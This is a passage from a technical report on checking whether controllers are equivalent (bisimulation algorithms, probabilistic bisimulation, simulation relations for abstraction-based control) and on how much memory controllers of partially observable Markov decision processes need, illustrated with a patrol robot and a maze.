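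A short argument also explains the table. In the end cells, both controllers choose the action from the cell alone. In cell 1, H performs m and K performs d, which are equal by assumption. H's new bit and the new heading are then both the action just performed, so they are equal again. This argument doesn't depend on the length of the corridor. If both controllers keep their direction in every inner cell, it also covers a corridor of a thousand cells, for which the table would have two thousand rows.

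Each state here has only one transition, so matching in one direction is the same as matching in both. When states have several transitions, both directions need checking. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shop's self-service scanner that, after a scan, enters one of two states, one of which does not let the customer cancel the purchase. A specification that always allows cancelling still simulates the scanner, because simulation does not require the scanner to offer every option. Wang and colleagues therefore mark some events as required and also check the reverse direction for those events only. This is ordinary simulation if no events are required, and bisimulation if every event is required and the specification has a single starting state.

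### When the check fails

A check can fail even when the loops are equivalent, because the relation may be badly chosen. Suppose an engineer pairs states whenever the cell and heading agree, whatever H's bit is. The relation then includes the pair (1, L, R) and (1, L), where H moves right and K moves left. The check fails at this pair, but the patrol never reaches it. The loops differ only if a mismatched pair is reachable from the starting pair through steps with equal labels. The engineer can recover the distinguishing trace by storing with each new pair the pair and label that led to it, then following these records back from the mismatch.

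A disturbance in the corridor can make the two loops behave differently. Suppose a push can turn the robot round as it arrives in cell 1, flipping its heading but leaving it in the cell. After the first move to the right, the loops may then be in states (1, L, R) with H and (1, L) with K. H never reads the heading, so the push doesn't affect its trace. Its bit still holds R, and the robot carries on to cell 2. K reads the flipped heading and sends the robot back to cell 0. The trace 0, R, 1, L is therefore possible with K but not with H.

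With the push included, K's loop still simulates H's, because it can match every step of H's loop by taking the outcome in which no push occurs. H's loop no longer simulates K's, because it cannot match K's early return. The direction that still holds doesn't help an engineer who needs K to patrol like H, because nobody can choose whether the push occurs.

When the push occurs, K observes the history (0, L), (1, L), the earlier example of why H and K are not open-loop equivalent. An open-loop check includes such histories because it gives both controllers every observation in every memory state they can reach. H and K can fail this check at the first observation. H's bit starts as L, so if that observation is (1, R), H moves left and K moves right. A robot that starts in cell 1 with heading R produces this observation even if its sensor works correctly. H and K are closed-loop equivalent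 from (0, L) because that starting state satisfies the relation, but changing the starting cell and heading without resetting H's bit can break the equivalence.

No deterministic memoryless controller that sees only the cell can match H, because H moves right in cell 1 at step 1 and left in the same cell at step 3. In general, a deterministic memoryless controller can reproduce a deterministic closed loop if and only if the loop never contains two different actions for the same observation. An engineer can restore this condition by adding the controller's memory to the observed state. The same construction is useful for POMDPs, in which the controller sees only part of the plant's state.

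### Letting an algorithm find the relation

For deterministic systems, the relation can be built from the pair of starting states. If the two states in a pair have different outputs, the systems differ. Otherwise, the procedure adds the pair of successors under each label and repeats the check until no new pair appears. The collected pairs form the smallest relation that can work. Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2009) prove in *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* that two deterministic finite automata (DFAs) are equivalent exactly when every input string leads them to states that both accept or both reject. The method also works for Mealy machines if one compares actions instead of acceptance. For machines with n₁ and n₂ states, there are at most n₁ · n₂ pairs to check.

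Hopcroft and Karp's algorithm of 1971 checks far fewer pairs. It starts with every state of both systems in its own group and merges two groups whenever it adds a pair that connects them. It skips any pair whose states are already in the same group. Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, so there are at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 merges. A data structure called union-find stores the groups and makes the time per lookup almost constant. Almeida and colleagues explain that this time grows so slowly that a factor of 4 bounds it for every practical input size.

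Suppose two controllers always perform the same single action, but one cycles through 9 memory states and the other through 10. The simple search visits all 90 pairs of states before it repeats one. Hopcroft and Karp's algorithm stops after 18 merges, when all 19 states are in one group.

Skipping pairs is safe because equivalence is transitive. If the relation contains (s, t) and (t, u), and both pass the check, then s and u also have equal outputs, and their successors are again connected through successors of t. Each collected pair must have equal outputs and successors that lie in the equivalence closure of the collected pairs, but the collected pairs need not form a bisimulation. *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2014) credits Bonchi and Pous with recognising that Hopcroft and Karp's algorithm uses this principle, known as bisimulation up to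 equivalence. *Trace semantics via determinization for probabilistic transition systems* gives a small example in which the smallest bisimulation has four pairs, but two are enough up to equivalence.

The original algorithm compared outputs only at the end. Almeida and colleagues compare them as soon as the algorithm reaches each pair of states, so it stops at the first mismatch. The worst-case running time stays the same, but the best case no longer depends on the number of states. They expect this to help most with randomly generated automata, which are rarely equivalent.

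Partition refinement works in the opposite direction, starting with large blocks of states and splitting them only when it finds a difference in behaviour, so it arrives at the largest bisimulation. It takes more work than Hopcroft and Karp's algorithm, but it classifies every state of both systems instead of answering the question for one starting pair. The simple version can take many rounds. For a controller that outputs 1 on every fifth step, the initial blocks are {0, 1, 2, 3} and {4}, and each of three rounds splits off one more state. *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (Heemstra, Martens and Wijs, 2025) describes a family of automata with n states in which telling some pair of states apart takes an input of length n − 2.

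Hopcroft's minimisation algorithm, also from 1971, saves work by limiting which blocks it uses as splitters. A splitter is a block used to divide other blocks according to whether their states lead into it. When a block that has already been used as a splitter is divided in two, the algorithm only needs to use the smaller half again. Each time a state reappears in a splitter, that splitter is at most half the size of the previous one that contained it, so this happens at most log₂ n times per state. Paige and Tarjan extended the idea to nondeterministic systems.

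In the table, n is the total number of states, e the number of transitions and ℓ the number of different labels or observations.

| Method | Suitable systems | Result | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pair search | Deterministic | Smallest bisimulation from one starting pair | ℓ · n₁ · n₂ |
| Hopcroft–Karp | Deterministic | Answer for one starting pair | Almost ℓ · (n₁ + n₂) |
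| Hopcroft | Deterministic | All classes | ℓ · n · log n |
| Kanellakis–Smolka | Nondeterministic too | All classes | e · n |
| Paige–Tarjan | Nondeterministic too | All classes | e · log n |

Groote, Martens and de Vink (2022), in *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement*, construct deterministic systems with only two actions on which every partition refinement algorithm needs time of order (n + e) · log n. The bound covers algorithms that split blocks using only the current partition. Other methods can be faster in special cases. For example, Paige, Tarjan and Bonic found a linear-time algorithm for systems in which each state has exactly one successor. It finds the cycles, identifies the repeating pattern of outputs on each, and works backwards along the paths that lead into them.

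Every closed loop of a deterministic controller and a deterministic plant has this form, because each state determines both the action and its outcome. For two such loops, Hopcroft and Karp's algorithm only has to follow two paths side by side. Each pair of states before a mismatch merges two groups, and so would the mismatched pair. Loops with n₁ and n₂ states allow at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 merges, so if the loops differ at all, they differ within the first n₁ + n₂ − 1 labels.

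When controllers are nondeterministic, bisimilarity becomes faster to check than trace equivalence. Almeida and colleagues extend Hopcroft and Karp's algorithm to nondeterministic automata by tracking sets of states instead of single states, but n states can give rise to 2ⁿ sets. They note that equivalence of nondeterministic automata is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. *Sound up-to techniques and Complete abstract domains* (2018) reports that a stronger way of skipping pairs can bring an exponential improvement, though the worst case remains hard. Checking bisimilarity takes only about e · log n steps. Since bisimilar systems always have equal traces, an engineer with a nondeterministic plant can check bisimilarity first and skip the slower trace check if it succeeds.

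In practice, the size of the product matters more than the choice of algorithm. Each added component multiplies the number of plant states, so a plant with many components quickly becomes too large to store. Heemstra and colleagues run the checks on graphics processors, which perform thousands of operations at once. In theory, DFA minimisation can run in logarithmic time on a parallel machine, but their straightforward implementation needs n⁶ processors, or a trillion for 100 states. For equivalence checking, they return to the simple pair search because union-find is hard to parallelise, and they build it into a model checker that can handle hundreds of millions to billions of states. Their equivalence benchmarks compare each automaton with a copy of itself, so the search cannot stop early. This makes them a fair test of scale, but the number of pairs equals the number of states rather than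 the worst case of n₁ · n₂.

### Random transitions

When transitions are random, matching a step also means matching its probability. Larsen and Skou introduced the standard definition in *Bisimulation through Probabilistic Testing* (1991). An equivalence relation R is a probabilistic bisimulation if, for every pair (s, t) in R, every label a and every equivalence class B of R,

P(s, a, B) = P(t, a, B),

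where P(s, a, B) is the probability of moving from s under label a into any state of B. In Larsen and Skou's model, the environment chooses the label, so the probabilities add up to 1 separately for each available label. In a closed loop the controller has already chosen, so they add up to 1 over all labels together. The matching condition is the same.

The definition compares the probability of reaching a whole class because equivalent behaviour can be spread over several states. Suppose a controller tosses a fair coin at some step and stores the result, but never uses it. It reaches each of two states with probability 1/2, while the same controller without the coin toss reaches one state with probability 1. All three states are in the same class, so both controllers reach that class with probability 1.

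The condition also distinguishes the previous section's early-toss and late-toss controllers. After the first step, the early-toss loop is in one of two states, and the robot turns back with probability 1 in one and 0 in the other. The late-toss loop is in a state where the robot turns back with probability 1/2. These three states belong to different classes, so the two starting states lead to those classes with different probabilities.

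Partition refinement needs one change to handle probabilities: it must separate states by their probability of reaching the splitter, rather than by whether they can reach it. Mohagheghi and Salehi (2023), in *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation*, give the running time for MDPs as proportional to the size of the model, counted in states and probabilistic transitions, times the sum of the logarithms of the numbers of states and actions. They speed up the calculation by using small blocks as splitters first, or by following the order in which blocks lead to each other, and by replacing sorting with hash tables. On standard case studies, this reduced the running time about tenfold on average. *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018) gives one generic algorithm for both plain and numerically weighted transitions, with a running time of order (n + e) · log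 n.

Definitions of equivalence differ on whether action names matter. For MDPs, Mohagheghi and Salehi allow one action to match another with a different name, as long as the probabilities agree. Under that definition, the two end cells of the corridor are equivalent, because L in one does what R does in the other. This is harmless when only the probability of reaching cell 1 matters. It would be wrong for comparing controllers, because the observer records L and R. Matching steps must therefore have the same label, as Larsen and Skou require.

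If two deterministic controllers run with the same random plant, the check is often simpler than the general definition suggests. One can use a relation that pairs loop states only if they contain the same plant state. If the controllers choose the same action in every pair, the plant's outcomes have the same probabilities in both loops, and one only has to check that each possible outcome leads to another pair in the relation.

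Suppose the robot's wheels slip with probability 0.1, leaving it in its cell, while the heading still records the last action. From (0, L), both controllers choose R. The robot moves to cell 1 with probability 0.9 and stays in cell 0 with probability 0.1. In both cases the heading and H's bit are R, so the relation "H's bit equals the heading" still holds. The slip makes the last two rows of the table of pairs reachable. Those rows also passed the check, so H and K remain equivalent.

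Now suppose that the heading records the last actual movement instead. If the robot slips in cell 0 on its first move, the heading stays L while H's bit becomes R, so the states are no longer related. But H and K are still equivalent, because in an end cell neither uses its record of the direction. We only have to enlarge the relation to include every pair in which H's bit equals the heading or the robot is in cell 0 or 2. This gives ten pairs, two for cell 1 and four for each end cell. After a slip in an end cell, the states are still related, because the relation includes every combination of bit and heading there. When the robot moves to cell 1, the bit and the heading both take the direction of that move, and a slip in cell 1 changes neither.

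## Carrying a controller over from a simplified model

The checks in the previous section need a finite closed loop, but the position and speed of a real robot vary continuously. Engineers therefore often design the controller for a finite model of the plant and then translate it back to the real system. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls such a model a finite abstraction, and each of its states corresponds to a set of states of the real system. The literature calls these sets cells, but this report uses "region" to avoid confusion with the cells of the robot's corridor.

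Abstraction-based control has three steps:

1. Build the finite model and restate the task in terms of its regions.
2. Find a controller that solves the task in the model, for instance with a shortest-path algorithm.
3. Translate this controller into one for the real plant.

The third step can turn a memoryless controller for the model into a history-dependent controller for the plant, depending on how the model and the plant are related.

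The restated task must be at least as strict as the original. A region counts as part of the target only if it lies entirely inside the real target, but it counts as an obstacle if any part of it touches a real one. The relation must also guarantee that every run of the real closed loop follows some run of the model's closed loop, with the real state always in the model's current region. If both conditions hold, a controller that succeeds in the model also succeeds in the plant.

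This guarantee preserves the specification but is weaker than bisimilarity, because the model's loop may have runs that the plant never produces. It also works in only one direction, since failing to find a controller for the model does not show that the plant has none (*Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, 2026).

### Alternating simulation

The set F₁(x₁, u₁) contains the states that the plant may move to from state x₁ under action u₁. It has several elements if disturbances can affect the outcome. F₂(x₂, u₂) is the corresponding set for the model. An action is available in a state if it can lead to at least one state. The relation R contains the pair (x₁, x₂) if the plant state x₁ lies in region x₂, and R(x₁) is the set of regions that contain x₁. Every plant state lies in at least one region.

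R is an alternating simulation relation from the plant to the model if, for every pair (x₁, x₂) in R:

- for every action u₂ available in x₂,
- there is an action u₁ available in x₁ such that,
- for every outcome x₁′ in F₁(x₁, u₁),
- there is a region x₂′ in F₂(x₂, u₂) with (x₁′, x₂′) in R.

"For every" and "there is" alternate because the controller chooses the actions and the plant determines the outcomes. An ordinary simulation matches whole steps in one direction. Here the plant must match the model's actions, because the controller was designed for the model, and the model must match the plant's outcomes, so that the plant cannot do anything the design did not account for. *Memoryless concretization relation* (Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues, 2024) attributes the idea to a 1998 paper by Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General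 Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (2026) lists later variants, including approximate and neural ones.

The definition leads directly to a translated controller. It stores the model's current region x₂, and at every step it does the following:

1. It applies the model's controller to x₂, which gives an action u₂.
2. It finds a real action u₁ that matches u₂ and performs it.
3. It observes the plant's new state x₁′.
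4. It chooses a region x₂′ that contains x₁′ and that the model can reach from x₂ under u₂, and stores it.

The relation guarantees that steps 2 and 4 are always possible, so by induction on the number of steps, the real state stays in the stored region.

Step 4 requires the most memory and computation, because the controller has to remember x₂ and u₂ and look up the model's transitions while the plant is running. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, note that a model may have millions of states and billions of transitions. A controller that contains all of this is often impractical to build, even if the controller designed for the model was a simple table.

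### Where the memory is needed

A controller that discards x₂ and recomputes the region from the current plant state can fail if regions overlap, because a state may then lie in several regions for which the model's controller chooses incompatible actions.

Calbert and colleagues give an example with five plant states. The plant starts in state 1 and has to reach state 5 without entering state 3. The model has six regions, and plant state 2 lies in two of them, b and c. The table shows what the model's action α does in the three regions that matter.

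| Plant state | Region | Under α, the model moves to | Matching real action | The plant moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | b | f, the target | 0 | 5, the target |
| 2 | c | d, the obstacle | 1 | 3, the obstacle |

The relation is an alternating simulation because each of the model's actions has a matching real action. A controller that always performs α takes the model from a to b and then to the target. The model never enters c, so the α-transition from c to the obstacle doesn't matter.

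In the plant, the first action leads to state 2. A translated controller with memory has recorded that the model moved from a to b, so it performs action 0 and reaches the target. A controller that uses only the current state may map state 2 to region c instead, in which case it performs action 1 and enters the obstacle.

A different memoryless controller, one that performs 0 in both state 1 and state 2, would succeed here. Alternating simulation guarantees that some translated controller exists, but not that the shortcut produces it or that it is memoryless. Reissig and colleagues describe a plant with the same structure as the patrol robot's corridor, for which no memoryless controller succeeds.

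In this example, the plant is the corridor, and its full state is the current cell. The model has four regions: cell 0, cell 2, and two copies of cell 1, called 1R and 1L. The model enters 1R when the robot arrives from cell 0 and 1L when it arrives from cell 2. Both copies contain the same plant state, so they overlap completely. In the model, a memoryless controller can patrol by moving right in 0 and 1R and left in 2 and 1L. This is K's rule, except that the regions now encode the heading.

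In the plant, the same rule needs memory. When the robot arrives in cell 1, the translated controller needs a record that the previous region was 0 to choose 1R over 1L. This record contains the same information as H's bit, so the translation has turned K into a version of H. The model's controller is memoryless only because the model's state already records part of the history.

### Memoryless concretization

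The shortcut fails because alternating simulation requires only one of the regions around the new plant state to be a successor in the model. Calbert and colleagues therefore require all of them to be successors. R is a memoryless concretization relation if, for every pair (x₁, x₂) in R:

- for every action u₂ available in x₂,
- there is an action u₁ available in x₁ such that,
- for every outcome x₁′ in F₁(x₁, u₁),
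- every region x₂′ in R(x₁′) belongs to F₂(x₂, u₂).

Only the last line has changed. The translated controller can now pick any region that contains the current plant state, apply the model's controller to that region and perform a matching action. Whichever region it picks next, the model could have moved there too, so the sequence of regions is always a run of the model's closed loop, even if an adversary picks the regions.

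The translated controller keeps any memory the model's controller has and adds none, so a memoryless controller stays memoryless. It no longer needs the model's transitions at run time, but it still needs a way to find the real action that matches each action of the model. A formula can often provide this. For example, an action of the model may stand for a local rule u = Kx + l, with fixed K and l, that the controller applies throughout a region.

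When no regions overlap, the new relation is equivalent to alternating simulation. Each outcome then lies in exactly one region, so "some region that contains it" and "every region that contains it" mean the same thing. A designer who divides the plant's state space into non-overlapping regions and can observe the state exactly gets a memoryless translation without any extra condition.

For overlapping regions, Calbert and colleagues show how to complete any model that satisfies alternating simulation. Wherever a real action matches an action of the model, they add a transition to every region that contains a possible outcome. In the five-state example, the action α in region a can lead to plant state 2, which lies in both b and c, so the completed model has a second transition under α, from a to c.

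This makes the memoryless translation safe but the task harder. The original model had two routes to the target, one through b and one through a region e that contains plant state 4. In the completed model, α may lead from a to c and on to the obstacle, so only the route through e remains. The model is also no longer deterministic, so the controller has to succeed for every successor of each action it uses, and searching for a path in a graph is no longer enough to find such a controller.

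Completion removes all of the corridor model's memoryless solutions. Moving right from cell 0 may now lead to 1R or 1L, so a controller that moves right in 1R and left in 1L may go back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever. The other three deterministic choices also fail. H still works because its one bit of memory supplies the direction. The memory has moved from the translation into the model's controller, where the designer can see it.

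Calbert and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose the condition fails for some x₁, x₂ and u₂. Then, for any action u₁ that the translation might choose, the plant can reach a state in some region x₂′ that the model cannot enter from x₂ under u₂. If a controller for the model chooses u₂ in x₂, the plant could then be observed in x₂ followed by x₂′, a sequence the model's closed loop cannot produce. The condition is therefore necessary if every possible reading of the plant's regions must be a run of the model, whatever controller the designer chooses. An individual controller may still carry over without it. The controller that goes through e in the original five-state model does so, because plant state 4 lies in no other region.

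### Feedback refinement

A memoryless concretization may still need the exact plant state, because the matching action can vary within a region. Real controllers often receive only a rounded measurement. Reissig and colleagues introduced feedback refinement for this situation. R is a feedback refinement relation if, for every pair (x₁, x₂) in R:

- every action u available in x₂ is also available in x₁, and
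- for every outcome x₁′ in F₁(x₁, u), every region x₂′ in R(x₁′) belongs to F₂(x₂, u).

This is memoryless concretization with the added requirement that the plant and the model use the same action. The plant's controller is the model's controller connected to a device that reports a region containing the current state. If the model's controller is memoryless, the plant's controller performs the same action throughout a region. Reissig and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary and sufficient for this arrangement to work with every controller for the model.

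Suppose a model of the corridor merges cells 0 and 2 into one region, "end", and the task is to move from either end to cell 1. The model can have an action "inward", meaning R in cell 0 and L in cell 2. Because no regions overlap, a controller that uses "inward" translates into a memoryless controller that reads the cell. A controller that receives only the report "end" lacks the information to choose between R and L. If it always performs R, a robot in cell 2 stays where it is. Reissig and colleagues use a plant of this kind to show that alternating simulation can require exact state information.

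For feedback refinement, the model must use L and R themselves. Either action may then lead from "end" to cell 1 or back to "end", so no controller can guarantee success in the model. But a controller that alternates between R and L until cell 1 is reported would succeed in the plant within two steps. This cannot be proved from the model, because merging the cells removed the information that R fails only in cell 2.

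Calbert and colleagues give a continuous example. A point lies on the segment from −L to L, and an action u moves it from x to x + u. The task is to reach 0, and the regions are the points to the left of 0, the point 0 itself and the points to its right. If u is constant throughout the left region, at most one starting point there lands on 0. The rule u = −x reaches 0 from every starting point in one step. Memoryless concretization permits this rule, but feedback refinement does not.

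Requiring the plant and the model to use the same actions is not enough to remove the need for memory. The corridor model with two copies of cell 1 meets this requirement, and the translation still needs one bit of memory. Memory becomes unnecessary only when every overlapping region is a successor.

Measurement errors make this requirement hard to avoid. Reissig and colleagues point out that even if a designer draws regions without overlaps, a state close to a boundary can be measured as being in the region on the other side, so the regions overlap in effect. They therefore relate each plant state to every region that the sensor might report, and check the feedback refinement condition for this larger relation.

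They also show why it isn't enough to treat the error as a disturbance that moves the plant. Suppose the goal is to reach state d, and a sensor confuses states b and c. Action 1 leads from b to d and action 0 leads from c to d, but action 1 in c leaves the plant in c. The controller performs 1 when the sensor reports b and 0 when it reports c. If errors moved the plant between b and c, the reports would always be correct and the controller would work. With a faulty sensor, the plant may stay in c while the sensor reports b at every step, so the controller performs 1 forever and never reaches d.

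*CSymPlan* (2026) applies feedback refinement to robot arms with many joints. For each action, its finite model includes every region the arm could reach under disturbances. Standard algorithms then compute controllers from this model that bring the arm to a goal or keep it within a safe set.

### Choosing a relation

A designer can therefore accept a controller with more memory or a model with more possible successors. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) measures this trade-off in a one-dimensional example. Five regions, q₀ to q₄, cover a line, and q₁ and q₂ overlap. The task is to get from q₀ to q₄ in as few steps as possible.

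Under alternating simulation, the best controller needs three steps in the worst case, going through q₂ and q₃. It must remember that it was heading for q₂, because the point where it lands may also lie in q₁. Under memoryless concretization, the first step may lead to q₁ instead of q₂, and the controller then needs another step to reach q₂, so the worst case is four steps.

The difference in the number of successors can be larger. In a two-dimensional example, the regions are overlapping discs, and another disc contains all the possible outcomes of an action. Alternating simulation only requires the successors to cover this disc, for which four regions are enough, while memoryless concretization requires them to include all fifteen regions that touch it. With more successors, a task that was solvable in the smaller model may have no solution.

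The same paper places these relations in a family of five and derives the controller's structure from the order of the quantifiers. A choice can depend only on what comes before it in the definition. In alternating simulation, the next region comes after the plant's outcome, so the controller can observe where the plant has gone before choosing the region. Predictive simulation, one of two relations the paper introduces, reverses this order, so the controller must choose the next region before the plant moves, and every outcome must lie in it. In feedforward abstraction, the other new relation, the next region must also be the same for every plant state in the current region.

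| Relation | What determines the real action | What determines the next region | What the translation has to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating simulation | Plant state, region, model's action | Old region, model's action, new plant state | Old region and model's action |
| Predictive simulation | Plant state, region, model's action | Region and plant state, with both actions, before the plant moves | Next region |
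| Feedforward abstraction | Plant state, region, model's action, next region | Region and model's action | Next region |
| Memoryless concretization | Plant state, region, model's action | New plant state | Nothing |
| Feedback refinement | Model's action | New plant state | Nothing |

In the one-dimensional example, a controller built with either new relation needs three steps in the worst case. A predictive controller can sometimes finish in two, because it can detect when the plant is in a part of q₂ from which an action leads straight to q₄. However, it must store a finer subdivision of the region. A feedforward controller can plan the whole sequence of regions in advance. The paper's construction of such a controller requires a plant whose trajectories the controller can steer towards each other. Otherwise, the outcomes from one region might not fit into a single successor.

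By the main theorem, if one of the five relations holds, the corresponding controller structure works for every controller designed for the model. The converse also holds, with an extra technical assumption for the predictive and feedforward cases. The proof treats the plant and the translating component as a single system. This system always has a feedback refinement relation to the model, so the two-way theorem of Reissig and colleagues applies.

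Calbert and colleagues observe that most existing methods avoid the choice by using either a deterministic model or regions that do not overlap. Alternating simulation is equivalent to feedforward abstraction when the model is deterministic, and to memoryless concretization when the regions do not overlap. Their framework assumes that the translating component can observe the plant's full state, and they leave partly observable plants to future work.

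## When the controller sees only part of the state

A controller that sees the full state of its plant can earn the highest possible reward without memory. If part of the state is hidden, it may need memory to do this, so removing the memory can lower the reward as well as change the route. The methods for comparing two given controllers still work, but finding a good controller or deciding how much it has to remember becomes much harder.

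### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of an MDP, a set of observations, and a rule for what the controller observes in each state. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) uses a function that assigns one observation to each state. It requires states with the same observation to offer the same actions, since otherwise the available actions would reveal information about the hidden state. In a more general version, the observation is random and may depend on the last action. This version can be converted into the simpler one with only polynomial growth in the number of states.

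The patrol robot with controller H already fits the definition, because H observes the cell but not the heading. The cell is still enough to predict the robot's movements, since it is a full state on its own.

When something relevant is hidden, the controller can still calculate how likely each state is, given everything it has observed and done. This probability distribution is called the belief, b. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

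b′(s′) = Ω(o | s′, a) · Σₛ b(s) · P(s′ | s, a) / N,

where Ω(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o on arrival in s′. The number N is the total probability of observing o, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the plant's future, so if two histories lead to the same belief, any further sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of further observations. One can therefore treat the POMDP as a fully observed MDP whose states are the beliefs, and a controller that acts on the current belief needs no other memory to be optimal. But this belief MDP usually has uncountably many states.

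### A maze that needs one bit

A robot starts at one end of a corridor, n steps from a T-junction, with n at least 2. The goal is in the left or right arm with equal probability, and an arrow at the start points to the correct side. All cells between the start and the junction look the same, and the robot can only move forward until it reaches the junction. There it turns left or right once and then observes either "goal" or "dead end".

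A memoryless controller receives the observation "junction" whichever way the arrow pointed. If it turns left with probability p, it succeeds with probability

½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½,

so neither a fixed choice nor a coin toss does better than chance. A controller with two memory states always succeeds. It stores the direction of the arrow, keeps it along the corridor and turns that way at the junction.

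The robot could instead remember a window of its last w observations. At the junction it has made n + 1 observations, and the arrow was the first. If w is at least n + 1, the window contains the arrow and the robot can always turn correctly. If w is n or less, the window is the same for both arrows and the robot succeeds half the time. A corridor of 100 steps therefore needs a window of 101 observations, although one bit is enough to store the arrow's direction. A language model's context window has the same limitation on a larger scale.

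Adding past actions to the window doesn't help here, because every earlier action was "forward". It would help if the robot had two interchangeable forward actions, F₁ and F₂. The controller could perform F₁ after a left arrow and F₂ after a right arrow, then repeat its last action at every step. A window with one observation and one action would be enough for a corridor of any length. This is the idea behind Alexander's theorem that past observations and actions can replace private memory.

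### A corridor that needs unlimited memory

Some POMDPs have no optimal finite-state controller. Suppose the corridor has an arrow in every cell instead of one reliable arrow, and each arrow is independently correct with probability 0.8. After each step, the corridor ends at the junction with probability 0.1, so its length has no limit. The plant is still finite because its state only needs to include the goal's side, the current arrow and whether the robot has reached the junction.

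Let d be the number of left arrows so far minus the number of right arrows. Each left arrow multiplies the odds in favour of the left side by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each right arrow divides them by 4. The belief that the goal is on the left is therefore

4ᵈ / (4ᵈ + 1),

which is 0.8 for d = 1, 0.94 for d = 2 and 0.98 for d = 3. The best controller turns left if d is positive and right if d is negative. It has to keep the exact value of d, because later arrows may reverse a lead of any size.

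No finite-state controller can do this. A deterministic controller with k memory states must end in the same state after at least two of the k + 1 histories made up of 2, 4, 6, …, 2(k + 1) left arrows. If both histories continue with the same number of right arrows, one more than the shorter history has left arrows, then the shorter history contains mostly right arrows and the longer one mostly left arrows. The controller is still in the same memory state after both, so if the junction comes next, it turns the same way in both cases and one of the turns is wrong. Random choices don't avoid the problem, since two of the histories must still share a memory state with positive probability.

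The loss can be small. At d = 5 the belief in the left side is 1024/1025, so a counter that stops at 5 in either direction rarely chooses differently from the optimal controller. But it is neither open-loop equivalent to that controller nor, in this plant, closed-loop equivalent.

### Making memory part of the plant

A controller with k memory states can always be rewritten as a memoryless one, provided that the plant changes too. The new plant is called the unfolding and contains k copies of every state and every observation:

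- a state is a pair (s, m) of an old state and a memory state;
- the observation in (s, m) is the pair (o, m), where o is the old observation in s;
- an action is a pair (a, m′), which performs a and writes m′ into the memory.

The action (a, m′) leads from (s, m) to (s′, m′) with probability P(s′ | s, a). If the original controller has action function λ and memory update δ, the memoryless controller for the unfolding is

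κ(o, m) = (λ(m, o), δ(m, o)).

For the maze with k = 2, the memory is one bit with values L and R. The original maze has 2n + 4 states: two for each position from 0 to n, one for the goal and one for the dead end. The unfolding has 4n + 8 states. The table gives a memoryless controller that always succeeds in the unfolding.

| Observation of the maze | Visible bit | Movement | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|
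| Left arrow | L or R | Forward | L |
| Right arrow | L or R | Forward | R |
| Corridor | m | Forward | m |
| Junction | m | Turn towards m | m |

The closed loop of the unfolding has the same states (s, m) and the same transition probabilities as the original maze with its two-state controller. If the observer records only the old observations and actions, pairing each state with itself gives a bisimulation. The unfolding moves the memory from the controller into the plant, so someone still has to give the robot a bit that it can write and read. The patrol robot's heading already provided such a bit, but the original maze has none.

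The unfolding also leaves the goal's side hidden. It lets the controller observe its memory of the arrow. If it revealed the side itself, the controller would not need the arrow, and its success rate in the corridor with unreliable arrows would rise to 100%, which no amount of memory can achieve.

Junges and colleagues use this product of states and memory to describe all controllers with k memory states at once. They leave the probabilities of actions and memory updates as unknown parameters, which gives a parametric Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are formulas in those parameters. States with the same observation share parameters because the controller cannot treat them differently. They prove that assigning valid probabilities to the parameters produces exactly the closed loops that k-state controllers can produce.

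For the maze, suppose the robot stores L with probability x after a left arrow and with probability y after a right arrow, and never changes the bit in the corridor. At the junction it turns left with probability u if the bit is L and v if the bit is R. Its probability of success is

½ + ½ · (x − y) · (u − v).

The product shows that the robot can do better than chance only if the bit depends on the arrow and the turn depends on the bit. If the robot starts by ignoring both the arrow and the bit, so that x = y and u = v, a search that adjusts one parameter at a time makes no progress, because no single change improves the result.

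### Comparing controllers is easier than finding them

Given two finite-state controllers and a finite POMDP, both closed loops are finite, so the earlier checks for probabilistic bisimulation apply. A proof may use the hidden state even though neither controller can observe it. To compare the one-bit controller with a window of n + 1 observations, we can pair loop states that have the same plant state. After the first step, we also require that the bit and the arrow in the window both point to the goal. Paired states produce the same action, and the plant then moves both to another pair, so the two controllers are closed-loop equivalent in this maze. In a corridor one cell longer, the same window loses the arrow and the equivalence fails.

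Citing earlier work, Junges and colleagues report that no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some controller has more than a given probability of reaching a goal while avoiding bad states. For memoryless controllers, the problem is decidable but NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. It is also at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots with a given number, a problem that nobody has been able to place in NP. It can be solved in polynomial space, although this may take exponential time.

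The unfolding extends this upper limit to controllers with k memory states, because it turns them into memoryless controllers for a plant k times as large. Limiting k makes the problem decidable. One can search for the best controller with two memory states and then with three, but no general procedure can determine when adding more will stop helping. Junges and colleagues found that a little memory was often enough on standard test problems.

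Randomness can sometimes take the place of memory. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example with three states, two of which look the same. To reach the third state, the agent has to perform action a in one of the lookalike states and action b in the other. A deterministic memoryless policy always performs the same action in both and never arrives, while a policy that chooses at random arrives with probability one. This works because a wrong action only delays the agent. Randomness doesn't help in the maze, where a wrong turn is final.

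### When two beliefs are equivalent

A controller can safely forget the difference between two histories if they lead to beliefs with the same future. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) compare two definitions of "the same future", bisimulation and equal probabilities for every trace. They include rewards as well as observations in the traces, and fix the sequence of actions in advance.

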